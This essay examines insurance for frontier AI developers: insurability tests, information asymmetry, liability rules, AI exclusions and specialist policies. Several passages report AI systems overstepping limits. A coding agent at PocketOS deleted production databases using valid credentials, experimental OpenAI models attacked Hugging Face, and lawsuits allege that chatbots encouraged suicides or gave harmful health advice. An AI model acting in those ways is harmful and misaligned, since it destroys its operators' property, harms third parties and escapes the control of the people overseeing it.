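# Should insurers audit frontier AI records before covering long-tail harms?

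## What makes a liability insurable?

Liability insurance pays what a business owes to people it has harmed. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face lawsuits as any manufacturer does, but insurers have very little loss history to use in pricing the risk. One proposed remedy is a pre-underwriting audit, in which the insurer would inspect the applicant's records and systems before underwriting, which means deciding whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. The inspectors would read training records, which show how the developer made a model, and deployment records, which show how people used the released model and how it behaved. Whether the audit is worth doing depends on what keeps insurers away. Some obstacles result from missing information, but others would remain even if the insurer knew everything the developer knows.

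In an invented case, a developer releases a model in 2026 that has learned, from bad training data, a wrong dosing rule for one common drug in patients with weak kidneys. No test before release covers that drug in those patients. This is a latent defect, a fault present at release that has not yet shown itself. A software firm builds the model into a tool for hospitals, doctors follow the tool's suggestions, and in 2030 several hundred patients with kidney damage sue the hospitals, the software firm and the developer. Insurers call this long-tail liability because the claims arrive years after the act or sale that caused the harm. The policy wording determines which year's policy covers them. An insurer quoting a price in 2026 has to guess at the fault, the number of patients who will encounter it, and what a court four years later will think the developer owes them.

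### What the insurer sells

The developer pays a premium, and in return the insurer promises to pay damages and settlements up to a policy limit. The developer pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible. If the patients win $80 million and the policy has a $5 million deductible with a $50 million limit above it, the insurer pays $50 million and the developer pays $30 million, made up of the deductible and the $25 million that exceeds the coverage.

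An insurer starts its price from the pure premium, the expected cost of claims. A 2% chance each year of a $50 million payout comes to $1 million a year. The insurer then adds expenses, profit and a margin in case the 2% is wrong. It also holds reserves, money set aside for claims that it expects but has not yet paid. In long-tail business, those reserves are based on estimates that nobody can check for years. Finally, the insurer passes part of the risk to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers, so that several companies share a loss too big for one.

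First-party insurance, which covers the policyholder's own property, is easier to price than liability insurance. A factory owner and a fire insurer can agree roughly what the building is worth, and a fire is soon discovered. Liability insurance is third-party insurance, which pays for somebody else's injury, and only if the policyholder is legally responsible. The insurer therefore has to forecast both the harm and how the law will treat it. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, also distinguish AI liability insurance from cyber insurance. Most cyber policies cover attacks from outside, whereas AI liability insurance covers faults in the product itself.

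### Six tests of insurability

The usual checklist comes from Baruch Berliner, a Swiss Re actuary who published *Limits of Insurability of Risks* in 1982. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a version with nine criteria. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts eight, compresses them into six, and scores a selection of AI risks on each. The two extremes in its table are hallucination, where a model states falsehoods with confidence, and foundation-model concentration, where one developer's model fails all of the many businesses that depend on it. The scores below come from that paper, but the last column is an inference from what each criterion requires.

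| Criterion | Hallucination | Failure of a shared model | Could an audit change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses come by chance | Met | Met | At the edges |
| Insurer can assess probability and severity | Met | Partly met | Yes |
| Losses are independent | Met | Violated | No |
| Maximum loss has a bound | Met | Violated | No |
| Premium suits both sides | Met | Violated | Indirectly |
| No intended harm or moral hazard | Met | Met | Yes |

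The row for a shared model describes an insurer whose many customers all rely on the same model. A policy for the model's developer is a different contract, but the developer is the common defendant in all those losses, so the hard scores probably apply to that policy too.

To be insurable, a loss must occur by chance. In the dosing case, the fault is no longer random when the insurer signs, because the model either has it or does not. The loss counts as chance only because neither side knows which. If the developer's staff had already seen the wrong doses in a test log, the insurer would be selling cover for a loss under way, and an audit might find that log. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, was more doubtful on this point than Leung and colleagues when it assessed generative AI in October 2025. It warned that without systematic validation of a model,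 an insurer struggles to tell whether failures occur randomly.

An audit can help most with assessability. Underwriters normally estimate probability and severity from past claims, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives the lack of a stable record as one of two reasons why the market cannot now insure extreme AI losses. The few figures that exist span six orders of magnitude. CSIS lists a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over an Air Canada chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This range slightly overstates the difficulty, because an underwriter would price a customer-service mistake, a fraud, an allegation and a copyright dispute separately, although CSIS treats all four as one failure, a system confidently generating false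 content.

Ge and Zhu's model helps to show which part of the unknown an auditor could reach. They write the loss from an AI system as

x = D × (l(a) + l(θ))

where D is the number of users, l(a) is the loss per user from errors that the company could reduce by putting in more effort a, and l(θ) is the loss per user from behaviour that nobody can yet foresee. Deployment records would tell an auditor about D, and test results would say something about l(a). The last term stays dark, although Ge and Zhu expect it to shrink as research advances. D matters a great deal. They cite a diagnostic system that reads a scan in 0.744 minutes against a doctor's 3.623, so it sees nearly five patients for each of the doctor's. Put it on 100 machines and one fault reaches almost 500 times as many people as one doctor's bad habit. (Their worked example is a simple statistical classifier for Covid-19. A frontier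 model has far more ways to go wrong, and l(θ) is presumably a much larger share of the total.)

Pooling makes an insurer's total losses predictable when the individual losses are independent. With 1,000 policies, each carrying a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss, an insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the bill will nearly always fall between $3 million and $20 million. If all 1,000 policies depend on one AI model and produce losses together, the average is still $10 million a year, but on average 99 years in 100 bring no claims and one brings a bill for $1 billion. Reading the developer's records might change the 1% figure, but it would not make the losses independent.

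The same goes for the maximum loss. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) mentions damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars, for instance if an AI system controlling critical infrastructure fails. Three of its seven authors work for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or for Aioi R&D Lab, and the paper describes cover for large AI risks as a possible growth market. But according to AI Frontiers, too, a catastrophe could exceed any single insurer's capital and strain reinsurers. Insurers can cap their exposure with a policy limit. Leung and colleagues rely on this when they score hallucination as bounded "by contract or claim limit", which is correct for the insurer's loss. The harm itself has no such cap, and the developer bears any loss above the limit, or the victims do if the developer cannot pay.

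A premium works for both sides if it covers the insurer's expected costs plus a margin for uncertainty, and the buyer still thinks the cover is worth the price. The Geneva Association expects uncertainty to raise premiums and lower coverage limits, hurting smaller businesses most. An audit could reduce the margin for uncertainty, but the audit itself would cost money.

The last criterion is intent. Insurers do not pay for harm that the policyholder meant to cause. Leung and colleagues include moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay, under the same heading. They score the shared-model case as having no problem on this criterion. That seems generous for a frontier developer, which decides how long to test its models and when to release them.

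The Geneva Association, which kept all nine of Berliner's criteria, was more pessimistic about generative AI overall. The most problematic criteria in its summary are maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. It was assessing AI in ordinary businesses, mostly users of the technology, and it called its own scoring subjective. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that such worries will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that older liability policies already cover some AI losses without naming them, and that cyber insurance grew from similarly small beginnings into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Cyber insurance is a fair precedent for everyday AI losses but a weaker one for a frontier developer's worst case, and CSIS estimates that the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature.

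### What the applicant knows and the insurer does not

Information asymmetry, the third of the Geneva Association's problems, is not a separate item in the six-part list. It is the problem an audit addresses most directly, and it causes harm in two ways.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier applicants to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose ten companies apply. Five are careful and will each cost $1 million a year in claims, and five are careless and will each cost $5 million. The insurer cannot tell which are which, so it charges everyone the average, $3 million. The careful companies might have paid $1.5 million, but they won't pay $3 million, so they leave. The insurer now has five customers who each pay $3 million and cost $5 million. An audit that separates the two groups would let it quote two prices and keep all ten. There are so few frontier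 developers that losing even one careful applicant would noticeably raise the insurer's average claims per customer.

There is little evidence that adverse selection already happens with AI. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses and found more demand for cover among firms that use generative AI heavily or have suffered a severe failure. That is consistent with adverse selection, but also with firms fixing their systems after a bad experience and taking insurance more seriously.

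Moral hazard works through the policyholder's effort after it has bought the cover. Suppose that $2 million of extra testing would cut a developer's expected claims from $10 million to $6 million a year. Without insurance the developer spends $2 million to save $4 million, which is an easy decision. With an insurer paying 75% of every claim for a fixed premium, the developer's own share of the saving is only $1 million, and it skips the tests. More generally, if the insurer covers a share ρ of each loss, the developer tests only when

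(1 − ρ) × $4 million > $2 million

that is, when ρ is below one half. Ge and Zhu build the same problem into their model: the insurer sees the losses but never the effort, and must choose a premium and a coverage level with that in mind. If the insurer could verify the testing, it could take its own $3 million share of the saving off the premium, and the developer would test again.

An audit before the policy is signed mainly addresses adverse selection. Moral hazard begins after signing, and to address it the Geneva Association suggests conditions in the policy, such as mandatory model audits, reporting duties and restrictions on use.

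CSIS calls information asymmetry the most fundamental failure and says that fixing it would make every other failure easier to repair. That is plausible for pricing, because underwriters do seem to lack much of the information they need. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collect little data on their customers' use of AI. But even a perfectly informed insurer would still face correlated losses and have limited capital.

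### The three grounds of liability

An insurer pays only when the policyholder is legally liable, so the premium depends on what an injured person must prove. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues set out the main rules in American law, which matters most here because the largest AI companies are American.

Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable injury. In the dosing case, the patients would have to show that a careful developer would have tested the drug on cases involving weak kidneys or noticed the bad data. The developer could answer that it ran every test customary in the industry at the time. If the court accepted that defense, the patients would recover nothing from the developer.

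Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from foreseeable uses of a product whose design, manufacture or accompanying information is defective. Lawyers often call this strict liability, which is a bit misleading, since injured people must still prove a defect. For a model with billions of learned parameters, identifying the defective part of its design may be no easier than proving carelessness.

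Full strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and carry a high risk of harm even when people take care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from somebody's dynamite. The person responsible for the tiger or the dynamite pays for the harm, however careful they were. If a court put frontier AI in this class, the patients would need to show only that the model caused their injury and that harm of this sort was foreseeable.

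Nobody can confidently predict which of these rules a court will apply in 2030. Henson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, recounts that American courts used to dismiss claims over algorithms early, citing free-speech protections and Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms, and resisted treating algorithms as products. She sees recent rulings as a turning point. The law firm Anderson Kill describes pending suits over the deaths of minors who had formed attachments to chatbots. The plaintiffs argue that the chatbots were defective products. Even negligence, the most familiar rule, fits AI awkwardly. The legal scholar Anat Lior told Insurance Business, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that the notion of tort liability breaks down when people cannot foresee what will go wrong.

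Uncertainty about which liability rule a court will apply is worse for an insurer than ordinary uncertainty. If the patients' injuries come to $100 million and they can prove a fifth of their claims under negligence, the developer owes $20 million under that rule and the full $100 million under strict liability. An insurer that thinks the two rules equally likely expects a loss of $60 million, but the actual loss will be either $20 million or $100 million. Selling more policies doesn't average out the error, because a single ruling can shift every claim in the same direction. Searching the developer's records wouldn't tell the insurer which rule the court will apply.

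### Would stricter liability help?

Many scholars of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) favour strict liability for AI because they expect negligence or defects to be too hard for victims to prove. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, thinks they have left out the cost of insurance. His view carries some weight because he is the Reporter, or lead drafter, of the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

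Geistfeld argues that liability insurance duplicates first-party cover that many injured people already have, such as health insurance. When they win against a company, its liability insurer pays for losses that their own insurer also covers. Suppose an injury costs $100,000, of which $70,000 is hospital bills covered by the patient's health policy. The patient has already paid to insure that $70,000 through health premiums, and pays again through the price of products whose makers carry liability insurance. Negligence limits this duplication because many claims fail. Under strict liability, far more would succeed, which would raise total insurance costs. Geistfeld grants that strict liability might also make AI safer, but argues that the people it protects lose out if the safety gain is smaller than the extra cost. If it prevented $10 million of harm a year and added $15 million in duplicated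 insurance, they would be $5 million worse off.

The size of that effect depends on how often health insurers reclaim their money from the company at fault, which removes the double payment, and on how much of the harm is the kind that first-party policies cover. Those policies cover most hospital bills, but not grief or pain.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* starts from the same health insurers but reaches the opposite conclusion. These insurers do not adjust premiums for the AI products a customer uses, so customers have no financial reason to avoid dangerous products or demand safer ones. Logue would therefore make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries, regardless of fault. But he requires, among other conditions, that the remaining risk be idiosyncratic and insurable. Accidents with individual robots or cars may meet that condition, but a fault in a model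 shared by thousands of businesses does not.

Weil makes a fuller case for strict liability for frontier AI in *The limits of liability* (2024). He argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of a more capable model, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. Under negligence, a developer can avoid paying whenever the victim cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Strict liability removes that requirement and gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also discusses compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced systems. He concedes that some harms would be too large for any court to enforce the award. For those, he proposes punitive damages in near-miss cases,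 which are smaller accidents that a company can pay for and that point to the larger danger. He admits that this fails if the catastrophe comes without a warning.

Geistfeld's argument is the stronger one where losses are modest and first-party insurance is common, which may describe most everyday accidents with AI. His objection is weaker for the large harms to strangers that Weil discusses, where even a modest gain in safety could outweigh substantial duplicated premiums.

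The liability rule also affects what an insurer needs to learn from an audit. Under strict liability, the insurer mostly needs to know how much harm the model is likely to cause. Under negligence, it needs to know how the developer's conduct would look in court, including which staff warnings managers read and which tests they skipped to meet a release date. Internal emails could seriously damage the developer's defense even if the model had excellent test scores.

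## What cover can frontier AI developers buy, and what do insurers check first?

Frontier developers carry the same policies as other large companies, including general liability and cyber insurance, but the limits are small compared with what the developers might owe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites specialist AI insurers who put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, said these companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". AI insurers have an interest in making the gap sound large, but the developers' own accounts are about as pessimistic.

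### What Anthropic and OpenAI have

IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that on 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its registration statement, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. National Law Review quotes the passages on insurance. Anthropic says its existing cover may not be enough for liability from misuse by outsiders, the models' own behaviour, or use in high-risk settings. For a catastrophe, it says, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise. It adds that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

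Companies about to sell shares list nearly everything that could go wrong, partly because investors can sue over a risk left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on how common such long lists are. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but better evidence about the insurance market, since Anthropic has presumably had to ask insurers for quotes. Reading Anthropic's records could give an insurer more expertise, but it would not increase the amount of cover the insurer can offer.

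The quoted passages give no dollar figure for Anthropic's cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* relays a Financial Times report of October 2025 that OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, enough to pay a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. That figure is now a year old, and Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had been given conflicting amounts.

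The same report said OpenAI was considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for claims. One option was a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*, a Greek summary of the report, adds that Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for liabilities such as cyber risk. A captive can easily get its owner's records, but unless it buys reinsurance, it pays claims with the developer's money and no outsider has examined the risk.

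### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most of the insurance that might pay for an AI loss is silent cover, meaning possible cover under an older policy that neither includes nor excludes such losses. Hindustan Times reports an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry is silent. Silent cover has some value, but the buyer learns how much only after a dispute. For example, a general liability policy pays for injuries caused by an "occurrence" (an accident), and National Law Review predicts that some insurers will argue that harm caused by an AI system doesn't count as one.

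Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy language for much of the American market. It published generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to general liability policies from January 2026. According to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, the broadest form defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses. The table applies each form to the dosing case and to a defamation suit; its last two columns are inferred from the forms' published scope.

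| Form | What it removes, if generative AI is involved | The kidney patients' claims | A defamation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Not excluded | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the products and completed operations part | Excluded | Unaffected |

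For a business that merely uses AI, much depends on the phrase "arising out of" in an AI exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) explains that a builder who used a chatbot for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job. Nearly everything a frontier developer sells is generative AI, so a general liability policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion attached would cover little more than accidents unrelated to its products, such as a visitor tripping in the lobby.

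W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went further and proposed wording that bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In *The coverage gap*, AI Central interprets this as extending to products that merely incorporate the technology. One of Berkley's forms applies to directors' and officers' insurance, which protects a company's leaders against lawsuits over how they ran it, and to errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Leung and colleagues describe a separate Berkley filing that also bars claims over developing AI.

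A widely repeated statistic is that 2,369 generative AI exclusions were in force across 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes traces it to Trades Coverage, a licensed seller of insurance to contractors, which found 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July, including the 2,369 in force. A year earlier there had been none. The growth is real, but Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* wrongly describes all 2,369 as general liability exclusions. The review also covered other lines, such as umbrella policies and errors and omissions. Trades Coverage also counted records state by state, so an insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably accounts for 40 records.

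A filing permits an insurer to add an exclusion but doesn't put one on any policy. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, lists AIG and Chubb among five large insurers that had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April. But according to AI Central, AIG told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions straight away. An AIG spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout limited so far and says policyholders should worry more about older exclusions, such as those for professional services or intellectual property, which insurers can also invoke against AI claims.

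Brokers are resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers in October 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. That threat may help a hotel chain that uses a chatbot, but a frontier developer has few other insurers to turn to.

### Policies written for AI

Affirmative cover is insurance that expressly covers losses caused by AI. The four best-known sellers appear below. Munich Re's limits come from Hindustan Times, and the others' come from Leung and colleagues.

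| Seller | What the policy covers | Limit | What the underwriting relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performing below an agreed standard | $50 million | Defined performance thresholds |
| Armilla | Liability for AI errors | $25 million | Its own evaluations of AI systems |
| AIUC | Liability for failures of AI agents | $50 million | Certification under its AIUC-1 standard |
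| Testudo | AI liability | None listed | Data on AI lawsuits |

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018, usually to companies that guarantee their model's performance to their own clients. If a company promises 95% accuracy and its model is only 90% accurate, the company owes its clients compensation and Munich Re reimburses it. The policy suits a model that gradually gets worse, but it would probably do nothing for the patients in the dosing case, because a model can be right 95% of the time and still be wrong about one drug for every patient with weak kidneys.

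Armilla, AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company) and Testudo are start-ups that design and sell policies, while established insurers put up the money for claims. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that the insurer Beazley provides the capital behind AIUC's policies and that AIUC's first public customer is the voice-generation company ElevenLabs. Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers who wrote the article, describes the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover as immaterial.

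If a developer could buy the maximum cover from Munich Re, AIUC and Armilla, it would have $125 million, or one twelfth of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Policy wording could reduce even that. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. An insurer could invoke a black-box exclusion against Anthropic by citing the company's registration statement, which says that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior" of their models.

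Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell specialty policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure regulators and investors, since even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and staked money on its assessment. For a developer with billions in cash, that reassurance may be worth more than the payout, in which case how carefully the insurer assessed the risk matters more than the coverage limit.

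Businesses that use AI have more choice. Munich Re's subsidiary HSB sells AI liability cover to small firms, and leading cyber insurers now add wording that expressly includes attacks carried out with AI. This cover also has gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a cyber programme with a $5 million limit might offer only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS used valid credentials to delete the company's production databases in nine seconds. Cyber policies generally require an intruder, so they may not cover such a loss.

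*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that affirmative cover will reach limits in the billions by 2030 if competing insurers cooperate extensively to build shared data and standards. Trout works for AIUC, which would profit from that market. The co-authors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers, but the paper notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

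### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to work out which AI losses the insurance market covers. They listed 55 threats, from hallucination to rogue agents, and 26 insurance items: 14 products with AI cover, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, they asked whether the insurer's public position was affirmative, silent, excluded or unknown. Three people separately coded every pair, using insurers' web pages, regulatory filings and the trade press. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code when they couldn't agree.

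In 969 of the product-threat pairs, the product had nothing to do with the threat or the public evidence was too thin. Of the remaining 461, they coded 243 as affirmative, 127 as silent and 91 as excluded. AIUC covered the most threats, 44 of the 55, while Armilla covered 30, Testudo 22 and Munich Re 12. Munich Re's materials focus on models that get worse over time, Armilla's on hallucination, and the cyber insurer Coalition's on deepfakes.

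Leung and colleagues call their headline result, that 52.7% of the visible positions are affirmative, an upper bound. Their coding rules count a product as covering hallucination if the seller's web page names it, and they say that marketing and contracts can differ. The percentage also depends on the choice of columns, more than half of which are AI products. They coded the Verisk forms as excluding only three threats, although they acknowledge that a literal reading of "arising out of" would exclude many more.

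The map also doesn't show how much cover is available. AIUC's 44 threats and Munich Re's 12 have the same $50 million maximum. Several of the 14 products are for start-ups, small firms or cloud customers, so a frontier developer either couldn't buy them or would find the cover too small to matter. The study is most useful as a record of what insurers advertised in the spring of 2026.

### What underwriters look at before they sign

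Some buyers can get cover without the underwriter examining the AI. A technology company can buy ordinary errors and omissions insurance with an AI clause added, and the insurer will price it on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a payroll tool. Insurance Thought Leadership gives this example and says that most AI underwriting that goes further relies on governance questions about who approves and supervises the system.

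Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* suggests some of the questions for companies that use AI agents: whether a named person is accountable for each system, what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task, and how the company finds AI tools that staff use without permission. The weakness is that applicants assess themselves. Cyber insurers used to ask whether a company had multi-factor authentication (a second check at login), and Proeve recalls that half the time the applicants who ticked "yes" hadn't installed it properly. Trout and colleagues see a similar gap in AI. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different groups different questions.

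A more demanding underwriter asks for documents. Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) lists bias-testing records, rules for human oversight, evaluation results, and model cards, which summarise what a model is for and how it performed in tests. These are the closest that underwriters currently get to training records. But the applicant writes the documents and usually chooses which ones to send, so an underwriter who receives 38 good test results can't tell whether the applicant ran 40 tests and left two out.

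Insurers then test the system itself. Armilla draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Before offering insurance, AIUC certifies a system under AIUC-1, which includes thousands of adversarial simulations (red-teaming), in which testers try to make the system fail. According to Hindustan Times, insurers of AI risks often rely on simulations like these, which amount to "a de facto audit of the underlying tech".

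A simulation shows only how the system behaved on the test questions, and the result can change with the questions, the tester or the version of the model. Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration that a test score predicts how often claims will arise or what they will cost. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful and would use scores in pricing as a substitute for claims history. Proeve seems right for now, because there have been too few claims to check. Even if scores can't predict the cost of claims, they might still separate careful applicants from careless ones, which would help with adverse selection.

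Testudo starts from lawsuits instead. These are real disputes, but they may give a skewed picture of future claims. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents, while litigation concentrates on intellectual property. An insurer that relied only on court files would therefore learn little about errors such as wrong doses.

The following table sorts the checks by the evidence they reach, going by these descriptions.

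| Check | Training records | Deployment records | Tests the finished system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard application form | None | Past claims | No |
| Governance questions | None | The applicant's description | No |
| Requested documents | Summaries and selected test results | Oversight rules, but not usage logs | No |
| Performance tests | None | None | Yes |
| AIUC-1 simulations | None | None | Yes |
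| Lawsuit data | None | None of the applicant's own | No |

No row in the table includes reading the developer's raw training runs, saved model versions or usage logs. In the dosing case, a performance test would catch the fault only if the testers asked about that drug in a patient with weak kidneys.

One small insurer took a closer look at an AI product before covering it. Orbital Witness sells a generative AI tool that checks property title documents in England and flags problems such as a short lease. First Title, a title insurer, agreed to cover the tool's errors on home purchases for up to £2 million each. Legal Futures reports that the cover costs less than £10 per policy, and that First Title spent much of the previous year examining the technology. It also continues to test the tool's output. This account comes from Orbital Witness's co-founder, Ed Boulle, who called the scrutiny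 "very deep" and was promoting the product at the time. He mentions tests of the output but no search of training records.

First Title must have been confident to charge only £10. Ignoring expenses and profit, it would break even if one policy in 200,000 led to a full £2 million claim, or one in 2,000 led to a £20,000 claim. An insurer can hope to check odds like these when the tool does one job and a conveyancer can compare its report with the title documents. It also helps that a mistake about one house rarely affects another. A frontier model does thousands of jobs, and for many of them nobody has a set of correct answers to check its work against.

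Applicants have reasons not to show insurers anything more revealing. David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith who represents policyholders, warns in Help Net Security that answers about governance can turn into warranties, promises that an insurer can later use to deny a claim. A developer that wrote that a person reviews every high-risk output might lose its cover for mistakes made in a month when nobody did. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse directors' and officers' cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally. He meant this as a way to help enforce a voluntary safety agreement, but it could also lead staff to write less down.

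Insurers have a legal reason not to inspect their clients' systems. Proeve, who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, learned there that an insurer could be sued if it scanned a client's network, found a weakness and did nothing about it, so it was safer not to know. He expects the problem to be worse with AI, because faults are harder to define and the client has no patch to install.

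## How late can a claim arrive, and which policy pays it?

An insurer that covers a model without examining it may not learn of a fault for years, because the fault must first injure someone, who must then work out the cause and sue. Searching the developer's records is most useful when a fault exists long before anyone outside the company could notice it.

### From fault to lawsuit

Computer attacks come to light quickly. Experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and California had sued by November. The state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian news report from tv3.lt.

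Harm from conversation or advice tends to take longer. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a boy who died by suicide after his chats with ChatGPT allegedly turned dangerous over about three months. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports a suit by parents who say the chatbot designed the schedule on which their daughter reduced her anti-seizure medicine. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says the chatbot's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

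There are only hypothetical examples of slower harms. Suppose the developer in the dosing case releases its model in January 2027 and retires it in 2028. Kidney damage emerges by 2030, and the patients sue in 2034. Or suppose a packaging company asks a model in 2027 which chemical is safe in a food wrapper and gets a wrong answer, and consumers develop cancer in 2050.

| Harm | From using the model to injury | From injury to lawsuit | Real or invented |
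|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Almost none | About four months | Real |
| Death of Mathias Habib | About three months | Six months | Real, cause disputed |
| Death of the epilepsy patient | Not reported | Under ten months | Real, cause disputed |
| Wrong kidney doses | Up to three years | About four years | Invented |
| Cancer from a food wrapper | 23 years | A year or two | Invented |

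The delays in actual cases are all short, but ChatGPT has only existed since November 2022. A harm that takes ten years to surface can't have produced a lawsuit yet, so the court record so far is poor evidence of how late claims will arrive.

### The chatbot death suits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Character.AI, its founders and Google settled her case and four others in January 2026. They disclosed no terms, so other insurers can't use the settlements to estimate what such a claim costs.

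Garcia's case produced an important ruling in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads her order as treating the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* calls that question open. Her order falls between these two positions. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design, but not where it concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The case settled before a trial could test that distinction.

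Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve such cases, including Raine's. By early August another judge had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits for private plaintiffs on 14 October, and that the organisation expects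 them to join the same proceeding.

States are suing too. Bernard and Hendrix count Florida's suit in June and eight more in October, so nine state courts are considering many of the same claims and could reach different conclusions. Oregon sued in November for at least $2.035 billion. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) relays a report that Oregon based this figure on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it.

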